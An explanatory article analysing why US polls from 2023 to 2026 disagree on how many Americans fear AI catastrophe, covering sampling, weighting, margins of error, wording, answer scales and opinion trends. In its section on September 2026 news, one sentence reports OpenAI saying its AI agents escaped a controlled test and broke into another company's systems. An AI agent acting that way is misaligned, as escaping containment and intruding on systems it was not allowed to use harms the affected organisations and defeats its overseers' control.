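# Why US polls disagree on how many Americans fear AI catastrophe

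## What do the polls say, and why can they differ?

Since early 2023, American pollsters have regularly asked the public whether artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or endanger its survival. The worry is that AI systems might one day escape human control, or might give dangerous people the means to cause a worldwide disaster. Some pollsters report that about a quarter of Americans share this worry, while others report about three quarters, sometimes within a few months of each other.

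Two polls from 2026 span most of that range. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Jain directs political data at The Argument, the magazine that ran the poll around the start of June. At the end of September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. Two weeks earlier, a poll by the news outlet Politico and the London polling firm Public First had produced a figure of 63%. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives that figure and the answers that make it up.

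Earlier polls also disagree. YouGov, an online polling company, found in April 2023 that 46% of adults were concerned that AI would end the human race, and YouGov (2025) reported 37% on the same question for March 2025. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, hired YouGov in July 2023 and announced a figure of 76% of voters in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. Yahoo also hired YouGov, in October 2025, and Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025) gives the result as 53%. Three more polls from 2023 come from *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024.

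| Pollster | Month | Question in short (pollster's own words in quotation marks) | Answers in the headline figure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | Jan 2023 | Worry that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | Very or somewhat worried | 55% | AI Impacts |
| YouGov | Apr 2023 | Concern that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% | YouGov |
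| Reuters/Ipsos | May 2023 | AI's uncontrollable effects could be "so harmful that it would risk humankind's future" | Agree | 61% | AI Impacts |
| Quinnipiac | May 2023 | Does AI endanger humanity or benefit it? | Endangers | 54% | AI Impacts |
| AIPI/YouGov | July 2023 | Concern about AI as a "threat to the existence of the human race" | Extremely, very or somewhat concerned | 76% of voters | AI Impacts |
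| YouGov | Mar 2025 | Same as April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned | 37% | YouGov |
| Yahoo/YouGov | Oct 2025 | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | Very or somewhat likely | 53% | Android Central |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | How likely is it that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | Likely | 27% of registered voters | Jain |
| Politico/Public First | Sept 2026 | How large is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% | The Express Tribune |
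| Quinnipiac | Sept 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

Results vary widely even among polls from the same year or the same company. The 2023 figures run from 46% to 76%, and the 2026 figures from 27% to 73%. YouGov did the interviewing for four of the ten polls, and those four range from 37% to 76%. AI Impacts also lists a survey with lower figures than any of these, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It estimated in April 2023 that only 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

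### How a pollster arrives at a percentage

The ten polls do not all cover the same population. Most cover adults, but The Argument surveyed registered voters and AIPI surveyed voters. Pollsters also find people in different ways. Some use a probability sample, drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population, so they know each person's chance of selection. Monmouth did this in January 2023, when it interviewed 805 adults by telephone. Others use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for pay, and select a group from it that resembles the population.

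YouGov selects its sample in two steps. It draws a random sample of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and then looks for members of its own panel who match them on traits such as age, race, education and region. It usually interviews more people than it needs. For a university poll reported in *National Survey of Likely Voters* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2025), YouGov interviewed 1,165 people and then used matching to reduce the sample to 1,000.

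Pollsters then weight the responses, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Suppose college graduates make up half of the respondents but only 35% of adults. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 divided by 50) and everyone else as 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 40% of the graduates and 50% of the others express fear, the raw result of 45% becomes 46.5%. In practice, pollsters weight by many traits at once. YouGov used gender, age, race, education, past turnout and vote, party and voter registration for its second AI poll of April 2023. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), which covers a poll of 1,007 likely voters, also lists whether respondents passed attention checks, the trick questions that catch people who click through without reading.

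Samples with the wrong mix of people are unlikely to explain the whole spread, because a faulty mix can move a total only as far as the groups in it disagree. In that second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. Even if one pollster interviewed only the younger group and another only the older, their results would be 30 points apart, well short of the 46 points between The Argument and Quinnipiac. Party matters less. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Samples may also be skewed by a trait that pollsters do not weight by, such as use of AI. YouGov found concern at 37% among people who never use AI tools and 63% among those who use them often, but that 26-point gap is also too small to account for the difference.

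Pollsters also choose which outcome to ask about, and the polls above use two. Some use threat wording, asking whether AI could threaten or endanger humanity without saying that humanity ends. Others use extinction wording, asking about AI ending or destroying the human race. News reports blur the two. The Reuters/Ipsos statement of May 2023 concerned effects harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk. The Star's *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* described this as a belief that AI "could threaten civilization". Daily Maverick (2023) wrote that the same 61% believed AI "poses risks to humanity", which a person could believe while expecting nothing worse than widespread fraud. Readers therefore need the topline, the document in which the pollster publishes the exact questions, in order, with the percentage choosing each answer.

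Polls also differ in their answer options. A concern scale runs from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned". On a likelihood scale, people state how likely or how large a risk is, in words or as a percentage. Reuters/Ipsos instead asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Polls can also differ in what they ask beforehand, and earlier questions can affect later answers, which survey researchers call an order effect.

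Last of all, somebody has to choose which answers to add up. This step involves no interviewing and can move the result more than any of the others. Four of the polls published enough detail to redo the sum:

| Poll | Strongest answer only | Two strongest answers | Published headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Apr 2023 | 19% | 46% | 46% |
| AIPI/YouGov, July 2023 | 24% | 43% | 76% |
| Politico/Public First, Sept 2026 | 17% | 37% | 63% |
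| Quinnipiac, Sept 2026 | 38% | 73% | 73% |

AIPI's figure of 76% is far higher than YouGov's 46%, but 33 of AIPI's 76 points come from people who were "somewhat" concerned, the third-strongest answer on its scale. Without them, AIPI's figure falls slightly below YouGov's. AIPI also described the total as the share of voters who "believe" that AI could eventually threaten the human race, though the question measured concern. Press coverage can distort the results further. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) is about the Politico poll, in which 26% of respondents chose the word "moderate" and another 22% called the risk very small or non-existent.

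None of these columns is the correct one. "Almost certain" is a much stronger claim than "very concerned", so the strongest answers in different polls do not express equivalent opinions. Comparing the columns does show that part of the disagreement arises after the interviews end.

### What chance can explain

A pollster who interviews 1,000 people would get a slightly different answer from another 1,000. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the standard margin of error is

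margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the population's. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin that covers this distance in 95 samples out of 100. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly (p = 0.5). With n = 1,000, the standard error is then 0.0158 and the margin is 3.1 percentage points.

The gap between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both polls have sampling error. For two independent polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of 3.1 points, the margin on the gap is 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 points. The gap between The Argument's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% is 46 points, more than ten times that margin. This is about twenty standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap of even five standard errors less than once in a million pairs of polls.

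Weighting makes the true margin of error somewhat larger than the simple formula suggests, because a sample in which some people count double behaves like a smaller one. Statisticians measure this with the design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a design effect of 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 adults. The simple formula gives a margin of 2.7 points for that sample size, and multiplying by √1.67 gives the 3.5 points the center published, the same margin as an unweighted sample of about 790 people.

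Not every pollster makes this correction, so the published margins are hard to compare. Public First reported a margin of 2.2 points for 2,064 people, exactly what the simple formula gives. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) reported 3.1 points for 1,770 people, compared with 2.3 from the formula, and AIPI reported 4.2 points in June 2026, compared with 3.1. Public First's poll looks much more precise than the other two partly because its margin leaves out the correction.

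Even if every margin of error were doubled, the gap between The Argument and Quinnipiac would still be about ten standard errors, too large to explain by chance. Chance does matter for the small changes between polls that make news. For example, YouGov reported that concern rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the rise was only just larger than the difference chance might produce between two samples of that size.

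The margin of error covers only the luck of who gets sampled. If a pollster put a loaded question to a million people, the margin would be a tenth of a point, but the wording would bias the answers just as much. The formula also assumes a random sample, and an opt-in panel isn't one. An online pollster who reports a margin is therefore assuming that matching and weighting have made the sample behave like a random one.

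### House effects, strictly speaking

When two pollsters disagree, commentators often call the difference a "house effect". The term comes from election polling, where it means a lasting difference between one polling organisation's results and others' on the same question, caused by its methods. Election pollsters all ask whom people will vote for, in more or less the same words. If one firm keeps putting a candidate three points higher than its rivals do, the wording can't be responsible, so the likely cause is how the firm finds and weights its respondents.

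Differences between polls on AI catastrophe usually aren't house effects, because pollsters rarely ask the same question. No other pollster in the table used Quinnipiac's question, so its 73%, 46 points above The Argument's figure, doesn't make it a "high" house. Quinnipiac itself asked a different question in May 2023. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, respondents then had to choose between AI threatening humanity and AI helping it, and 54% chose the threat. Because the question changed, the rise from 54% to 73% is not a trend.

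In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several pollsters put the sentence to the public within weeks, so their results, which AI Impacts lists, can be compared directly. Rethink Priorities found 59% agreeing and 26% disagreeing in early June. Two days later, YouGov found 55% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. The four-point gap in agreement is slightly more than chance would usually produce with samples of 2,000 or more, before allowing for weighting. The gap in undecided respondents was larger, at about 15% for Rethink Priorities and 27% for YouGov. Among people who took a side, agreement was higher in YouGov's poll, at 75% compared with 69%.

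AIPI put the same sentence to voters in July, with YouGov again doing the interviewing, and 70% agreed. YouGov's two surveys were fifteen points apart, while the results from two rival organisations were within four points of each other, so a difference between polling companies does not explain the fifteen-point gap. AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults and asked many other questions about AI's dangers around the sentence, and either difference may have contributed.

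The sentence is about a policy priority, and people can agree with it without being very afraid. There is less evidence about fear itself. YouGov mentions that in April 2023 another firm, Conjointly, asked YouGov's question about the end of the human race and got similar results. One match can't show that house effects are small, since a house effect is by definition something that persists over many polls, but it does count against their being enormous.

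### Comparing polls that differ in one thing

The possible causes are easier to keep apart with some notation. Write a published percentage R as

R = O + W + S + C + P + E

where O is opinion at the time of the poll, W the effect of the wording, S the effect of the answer scale (including the choice of which answers to add up), C the effect of context, meaning the earlier questions and text, P the effect of the people in the sample, and E the luck of the draw. For any single poll this is useless, with one known number and six unknown ones. Subtract one poll from another, though, and every term that the two have in common drops out. If they share everything except the wording, the difference between them is the effect of the wording, give or take chance.

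YouGov's 46% and AIPI's 76% in 2023 are hard to compare because the polls differed in wording, scale, context and population, and were taken three months apart. Wording could account for 20 of the 30 points and scale for 10, or the reverse. Both polls drew on the same company's panel, though, so opt-in recruitment as such can't have produced the gap. YouGov's polls of April 2023 and March 2025 are much easier to compare because they used the same question, the same scale and the same company's panel. The 9-point fall between them reflects either a change of opinion or a change in the surrounding questions.

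Few pairs of polls differ in only one respect, partly because pollsters tend to pair certain wordings with certain scales. In the table, the polls with a concern or worry scale mostly use threat wording (Monmouth, AIPI and Quinnipiac in 2026, at 55% to 76%), while the polls with a likelihood scale all use extinction wording (Yahoo/YouGov, The Argument and Politico, at 27% to 63%). Comparing these two groups can't show whether the wording or the scale explains the higher numbers. YouGov's own question makes it possible to tell the two apart because it combines extinction wording with a concern scale. No poll in the table combines threat wording with a likelihood scale.

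The notation also makes two assumptions that may be false. The first is that the effects add up, but a change of wording might matter a great deal on a concern scale and hardly at all on a likelihood scale. The second is that people already hold an opinion, O, which the question only distorts. Subtracting one poll's result from another's shows how much the results differ between two ways of asking, but never reveals O itself.

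A more basic limit is that nobody randomly assigned respondents to these polls. When a pollster randomly splits one sample and gives each group a different wording, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so any gap larger than chance would explain must come from the wording. Separate polls always differ in something besides the factor being studied, even if only in that week's news.

YouGov's polls of April 2023 show how far this can mislead. Early in the month, YouGov asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, mentioning an open letter by technology leaders and their fears, and 69% supported a pause. Some days later, it asked a new sample, split at random between three wordings. Support was 61% with the original wording, 57% with a bare question that left out the letter, and 60% with a version that added the critics' side.

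The results from the first poll and the bare question differ by 12 points. The random split puts the effect of the letter at about 4 points, and with roughly 330 people per version, even that difference could be due to chance. Without the split, an analyst would have attributed the whole gap to the letter. The other 8 points separate two groups of people who read exactly the same words. Between the two polls, the open letter became older news, and YouGov moved the pause question from before the question on human extinction to after it and switched from surveying adults to surveying adult citizens. The two polls cannot show which of these changes mattered.

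## How much of the gap is real change in opinion over time?

AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, and Americans may have changed their minds about it. If they did, two polls taken a few months apart could give very different figures and both be right. To measure this change, a pollster has to repeatedly ask new samples the same question with the same answer options. YouGov has done this at least six times in three years with a question about AI causing the end of the human race.

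### YouGov's question from 2023 to 2026

YouGov ran the largest of these polls on April 3, 2023, and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the result for late 2024. The remaining figures come from YouGov's toplines (YouGov, 2025; YouGov, 2026) and its article on its June 2025 poll.

| Field dates | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin of error (points) | Change from previous poll | Margin on the change |
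|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | 0.9 | | |
| Nov 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | 2.9 | −3 | 3.0 |
| Nov 27–Dec 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 3.8 | −7 | 4.8 |
| Mar 5–7, 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 4.0 | +1 | 5.5 |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 4.0 | +6 | 5.7 |
| Mar 31–Apr 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 3.8 | +2 | 5.5 |

YouGov published the last three margins of error, and the first three are estimates that allow for weighting in the same way. YouGov's recent toplines give the standard deviation of the weights, s. When the weights average one, the design effect is roughly 1 + s². In March 2025 s was 0.921, so the design effect was 1.85, which produces YouGov's margin of 4 points. The estimates for the older polls assume a design effect of 1.7, which is typical of the later polls. The margin on a change between two polls is √(m₁² + m₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the polls' margins.

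Two of the five changes exceed their margins: the 7-point fall between November 2023 and late 2024 and, only just, the 6-point rise between March and June 2025. With five comparisons, the chance that at least one would exceed its margin by luck alone is more than one in five.

Averaging neighbouring polls gives a firmer answer. The two polls from the winter of 2024–25 average 36.5%, which is 9.5 points below April 2023, with a margin of error of about 3 points on the difference. The next two polls average 44%, a rise of 7.5 points with a margin of error of about 4. Chance is unlikely to explain either change. Concern fell and then recovered, and by April 2026 it was within a point of its April 2023 level.

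Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share who were "not very" or "not at all" concerned fell from 49% to 38%. This drop is larger than the rise in concern because the share who were unsure also grew, from 15% to 18%.

Adding a similar but differently worded question to a series like this can make a change in wording look like a change in opinion. In early 2026, YouGov asked people how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were at least somewhat concerned. Adding that figure to the series would show a 4-point rise within about a month, but the question had also changed.

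### Did opinion change, or only the surveys?

YouGov kept the question's wording but changed the population it polled and where the question appeared. The 2023 polls in the table covered all adults, while the 2025 and 2026 polls covered adult citizens. The question came third in April 2023, tenth among the questions YouGov released from its March 2025 poll, and thirtieth in April 2026, straight after items on conscious AI, chatbots that encourage self-harm, and the use of deadly force. Respondents who have just considered those subjects might be more inclined to worry about the end of the human race. However, concern stayed at 46% when YouGov changed the earlier questions in its second poll of April 2023.

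The share of workers concerned about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut because of AI barely changed across YouGov's surveys. It was 35% in July 2023, 34% in August 2024, 35% in June 2025 and 36% in April 2026. This share should also have risen if the later surveys had put people in an anxious mood or had happened to reach more anxious people. YouGov also opened its March 2025 and April 2026 surveys by asking how people felt about advances in AI, before any other released question could influence their answers. Both times 47% chose "concerned", and the share choosing "scared" went from 22% to 23%.

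The share of Americans expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in April 2026. Concern about extinction followed much the same course. The society question came second in the March 2025 and April 2026 surveys, so later questions can't explain the rise. Most likely, Americans grew more pessimistic about what AI would do to the world, while their feelings about AI and their fears for their own jobs stayed about the same.

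Pew Research Center (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, has a longer series on a milder question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in early August 2023. It then stayed between 50% and 52% in the summers of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

Pew's series therefore shows one large shift in general opinion, in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Monmouth conducted its poll during that period, in January 2023, so opinion may have changed between its 55% result and the polls taken that summer. Pew found no dip to match YouGov's, though. Its figures were 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025, before and after YouGov's low point. People may have stayed uneasy about AI in general while thinking less about extinction. Some of YouGov's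 dip may also have come from the surveys themselves rather than a change in opinion. Pew's question is too broad to show whether either explanation is right.

### Liberals and conservatives have moved apart

The overall share of people who are worried can stay steady even when opinion shifts a lot in one group, or in opposite directions in different groups. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

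Groups within a poll have wider margins of error than the whole sample, but the 19-point rise among liberals is too large to dismiss as sampling error. Even if only 300 liberals had answered each time, the margin on the change would be about 10 points with YouGov's usual weighting. The one-point fall among conservatives is indistinguishable from no change.

The split between liberals and conservatives also limits how much the national total could have changed. Suppose 30% of adults are liberal, 35% are conservative, and the other 35% are moderate or something else. The rise among liberals then adds almost 6 points to the total, and the change among conservatives subtracts less than one. If concern stayed the same among everyone else, the total rose by about 5 points after 2023. If it rose as much among them as among liberals, the total rose by about 12. YouGov's 2023 totals were 43% and 46%,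 so concern in September 2026 was probably between 48% and 58%, well below Quinnipiac's 73%.

Other YouGov polls point to a similar divide between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll on September 18–21. The divide probably predates that month's news, because 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were already concerned about "a technology" ending the human race in the poll from early 2026.

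One earlier result seems to contradict this, but it is weak evidence of which party feared AI more. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 18% of Republicans chose AI, compared with 12% of Democrats. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change and 35% chose a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI.

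The ideological divide makes the political balance of a sample slightly more important than it was in 2023. If a sample had five percentage points too many liberals and five too few conservatives, the error would have changed the 2023 total by less than a fifth of a point. With the 2026 figures, it would add about 0.9 points.

### Reuters/Ipsos: three polls, no clear trend

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have also polled on the subject more than once, but their results may not form a second series. In their May 2023 poll of 4,415 adults, which The Star reported, 61% saw a risk to humankind's future, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure.

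Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,446 adults on August 13–18, 2025. GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 58% feared AI "could risk the future of humankind" and 20% disagreed, while 67% feared AI would have uncontrollable consequences and 14% disagreed. The 2023 statement combined both ideas in one sentence. By GovTech's account, the 2025 poll asked about them separately, so the questions differ.

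If the change in wording had little effect, the fall from 61% to 58% would be about as large as chance could produce with samples of this size, after allowing for weighting. Among people who either agreed or disagreed, the share who agreed was 73% in 2023 and 74% in 2025. The two polls therefore show no sign that fear of AI rose or fell over those two years, but the new wording could have hidden a change.

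The September 2026 poll doesn't extend the comparison, because Reuters's *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) includes no new figure for humankind's future. The four-day online survey of 1,277 adults ended on September 20. The reported questions cover AI's impact on society, the conduct of AI companies and the pace of development.

In the poll's own short trend, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. That was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, which explains the headline about a new high. However, the poll's margin of error was 3 points. If the August poll had a similar one, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

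### The news of September 2026

Several of the highest figures date from September, an unusual month for news about AI and catastrophe. Early that month, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the same company, had put the chance of such an outcome within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies were calling for slower development and stronger oversight. According to OpenAI, its AI agents had escaped a controlled test over the summer and broken into another company's systems.

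Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters, which produced the low figure of 27%, ran from May 29 to June 3, before all this. YouGov's 45% is older still. The Politico poll was out by September 16, when The Express Tribune linked it to recent warnings from industry figures. Reuters/Ipsos interviewed people on September 17–20, and the YouGov poll on how serious the risks are began a day later. Quinnipiac's figure came last, in a release dated September 30.

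The Politico result can't show whether the news frightened people, because a single poll can't show how its respondents would have answered a month before. Landymore nevertheless presented it as a sign that most Americans had accepted AI leaders' warnings. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is the Reuters/Ipsos question on AI's impact, on which disapproval rose by those 3 points between August and September. The news had reached people by then, since 69% of respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for slower development and more oversight. If the coverage had transformed public opinion, answers to even such a general question should have shifted more. But fear of extinction, the actual subject of the news, may have risen more than general disapproval did.

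YouGov's September figures don't isolate the effect of the news either, because they compare 2026 with 2023. The rise among liberals could have happened gradually over those three years or suddenly at the end. The total of 45% in April 2026 suggests that some of it came late, unless other groups had become less worried by then.

### How many points timing can explain

Timing can account for only part of the 46-point gap between The Argument's poll in early June and Quinnipiac's in late September. The figure on YouGov's question was 45% in April and probably between 48% and 58% in September. If all of that rise happened between the two polls, timing accounts for 3 to 13 points of the gap. The 13-point estimate assumes that moderates moved as far as liberals, and it still leaves 33 points unexplained. The Reuters/Ipsos trend suggests that the lower end of the range is more likely.

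Timing explains even less of the difference between the polls of 2023 and those of spring 2026. AIPI's 76% in July 2023 and The Argument's 27% in June 2026 are 49 points apart, but YouGov found nearly the same level of concern in April 2026 as in April 2023. Concern dipped in between, but the dip had largely reversed by mid-2025, so it can't explain a low figure a year later.

Polls taken at the same time disagree too. In May 2023, the Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac figures were 7 points apart. The clearest case is from August 2025, when YouGov ran a survey on the likely causes of human extinction (August 14–16) during a Reuters/Ipsos poll (August 13–18). Only 16% of YouGov's respondents put robots or AI among their three choices, while 58% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll feared that AI could risk the future of humankind. This 42-point gap is almost as wide as the one between The Argument and Quinnipiac.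 Seven weeks earlier, YouGov had found 43% concerned about AI ending the human race. A person can share that concern and still think nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely to cause extinction.

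## Does asking about a threat rather than extinction raise the number?

Asking about a threat rather than extinction seems to raise the number, but by much less than the gaps between headlines. More people should be willing to say that AI could threaten humanity than that it will wipe humanity out, because the first claim is weaker. Many people use this difference to explain the widest gaps between polls, since real change in opinion can't explain them. The pair of polls that seems to show the effect best also has a problem with its answer options.

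### What a person accepts by saying yes

Pollsters have asked about harm to people, threats to human survival and the end of the human race. A person can expect one of these without expecting anything worse. An AI system that shuts down a hospital's computers harms people without threatening the species. Humanity can also survive a threat, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, so someone can consistently believe that AI could threaten humanity but won't end it.

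The verb in the question also affects the number. Suppose Maria puts the chance that AI ever kills everyone at 5%. She can say that AI "could" end humanity but deny that it "will", because "will" requires a probability above about a half and "could" requires only one too large to ignore. If everyone's estimate lay between 1% and 40%, nearly all of them might accept "could" and none of them "will".

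Pollsters who ask about a threat also tend to use the weaker verb "could". In the Monmouth University Poll (2023), interviewers asked how worried people were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". In September 2026, Quinnipiac used two hedges in the phrase "could potentially threaten human survival".

YouGov asked how concerned people were, if at all, by "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The word "will" makes the question look far more demanding than it is, because being concerned by the possibility that something will happen is very close to being concerned that it could happen. The same person might well answer "somewhat concerned" to both YouGov and Monmouth. The questions differ mainly in that YouGov's is about the end of the human race and not a threat to its existence. Even that difference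 is modest, since the reason to worry about such a threat is that the human race might cease to exist.

A time limit can make a large difference. Rethink Priorities (2023) estimated 9% for extinction within ten years and 22% for extinction within fifty. But YouGov, Monmouth and Quinnipiac set no time limit, so time limits can't explain why their results differ from one another.

### The AI Policy Institute's 76%

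The gap between YouGov's 46% and AIPI's 76% appears to show the wording effect clearly, since both polls used YouGov's panel. YouGov's own poll asked about the end of the human race. Its poll for AIPI asked voters about a "threat to the existence of the human race", which AIPI's release describes as one that AI "could eventually pose". That phrasing matches Monmouth's almost word for word.

A good deal else differed. YouGov surveyed all adults and asked only two questions before the one on extinction. AIPI surveyed 1,001 voters on July 18–21. Its survey contained more than twenty other questions on AI, and for eleven of them respondents first read brief arguments. The answer options differed as well, as the full results show:

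| Poll | Outcome | Extremely | Very | Somewhat | Not very / not too | Not at all | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, Jan 2023 | Threat | not offered | 25% | 30% | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| YouGov, Apr 2023 | End | not offered | 19% | 27% | 23% | 17% | 13% |
| AIPI/YouGov, July 2023 | Threat | 24% | 19% | 33% | not offered | 18% | about 6% |
| YouGov, Nov 2023 | End | not offered | 18% | 25% | 24% | 23% | 11% |

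The AIPI answers, which AI Impacts lists, include nothing between "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned. A mildly uneasy person therefore had to choose between "somewhat", which counted towards the headline figure, and "not at all", which overstated their calm. YouGov's April poll also offered "not very concerned", and its 46% excludes the 23% who chose that answer. If they had all faced AIPI's choice and picked "somewhat", YouGov's figure would have been 69%, within 7 points of AIPI's.

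The share of respondents who were not at all concerned supports this reading. It was 17% with YouGov's extinction wording in April and 18% with AIPI's threat wording in July. If the word "threat" had frightened many people who were calm about extinction, AIPI's share should have been clearly lower. However, YouGov's figure had reached 23% by November, so one could argue that it was already rising in July and that the threat wording lowered AIPI's. That would allow for an effect of a few points, but hardly one of 30.

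Comparing polls that used identical wording also helps estimate how much of the gap wording can explain. Both AIPI's poll and YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023) used the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but agreement was 15 points higher in AIPI's poll. Something other than wording must have caused that difference.

Suppose the same influences also added 15 points to AIPI's figure on the threat to human existence. In the notation of the first section, that leaves

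W + S = 30 − 15 = 15 points

for the wording and the answer scale together. The scale alone could fill those 15 points if about two thirds of YouGov's "not very concerned" group (15 out of 23) would have moved up to "somewhat". Nobody knows whether they would have, and the other influences may not have affected both questions equally. Still, the pair is compatible with a wording effect of zero, which makes it a poor illustration of one.

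### The same threat, with ordinary answer options

Monmouth's poll is a better comparison. Its question asked about the same outcome as AIPI's and used the same verb, but its four answer options ranged from "very" to "not at all" worried, much like YouGov's. Monmouth found 55% worried in January 2023, 21 points below AIPI's result and only 9 above YouGov's April result.

Part of the 9-point gap comes from people who were unsure. They made up 13% of respondents in YouGov's April poll but almost none in Monmouth's, perhaps because Monmouth's interviewers noted "don't know" only when people volunteered it. Among people who gave an opinion, 56% were worried in Monmouth's poll and 53% were concerned in YouGov's, a gap of about 2 points. The same comparison gives a gap of 6 points with YouGov's second April poll, which had fewer unsure respondents (46% concerned, 47% not), and 8 points with the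 November poll. Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so chance alone could produce the 2-point gap, and the 6-point gap is only just outside that margin.

Leaving out the unsure assumes that they would have divided like everyone else if pressed. But if they were mostly people with little interest in AI, most of them might have said "not too worried", and the gap would be closer to the original 9 points.

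Monmouth also polled before April, and general concern about AI rose during the first half of 2023. Its question might have drawn a higher figure in April, which would make the wording effect larger than these gaps suggest. The two polls also differ on who is worried. Monmouth found worry rising with age, from 46% of adults under 35 to 61% of those aged 55 and over, while in YouGov's second April poll the young were twice as concerned as the old. Asking about a different outcome seems unlikely to reverse the age pattern. The two pollsters may have reached different sorts of people, in which case some of the agreement between their totals is luck.

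Even so, Monmouth's result counts against the idea that threat wording alone produces a figure of three quarters. Monmouth had asked Americans the same question in April 2015, when 44% were worried, fewer than YouGov later found when it asked about a harsher outcome. Quinnipiac found 54% in May 2023, though it asked people to choose between danger and benefit to humanity. That spring, the only clearly higher result from a pollster without a cause to promote was 61%, from Reuters/Ipsos, which asked people to agree or disagree with a statement.

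### Quinnipiac's 73%

The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll is harder to reconcile with a small effect. It found 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Because the poll offered two answers on each side, unbalanced options can't explain its result as they do AIPI's.

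When YouGov asked about extinction the same month, even among liberals 61% were concerned, 12 points below Quinnipiac's 73% for the whole country. With the population shares assumed earlier, liberals and conservatives together contribute about 34 points to YouGov's national total. Even if all of the remaining 35% of adults were concerned, the total would be about 69%, still below Quinnipiac's figure.

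A more realistic total is the 48% to 58% estimated earlier, which leaves a gap of 15 to 25 points. Unsure respondents also account for some of that gap. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), the poll from the end of March, 18% were not sure. If the same share were unsure in September, concern among people with an opinion was between 59% and 71% in YouGov's poll, compared with 74% in Quinnipiac's. That narrows the gap to between 4 and 16 points. The range is wide almost entirely because it is unknown how moderates answered YouGov's poll.

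The difference in outcome alone probably can't account for the upper half of that range. Monmouth's threat wording scored 9 points higher than YouGov's extinction wording in 2023, before any adjustment for unsure respondents, and Quinnipiac's scored 15 to 25 points higher in 2026. The difference between a threat and extinction was the same in both years, so if the gap really widened, something else must have widened it. Possible causes include Quinnipiac's extra hedge ("potentially"), its way of recruiting respondents, and that September's news about AI agents escaping control. Such news is easier to describe as a threat to survival than as the end of the human race, so it may have raised the threat number more than the extinction number.

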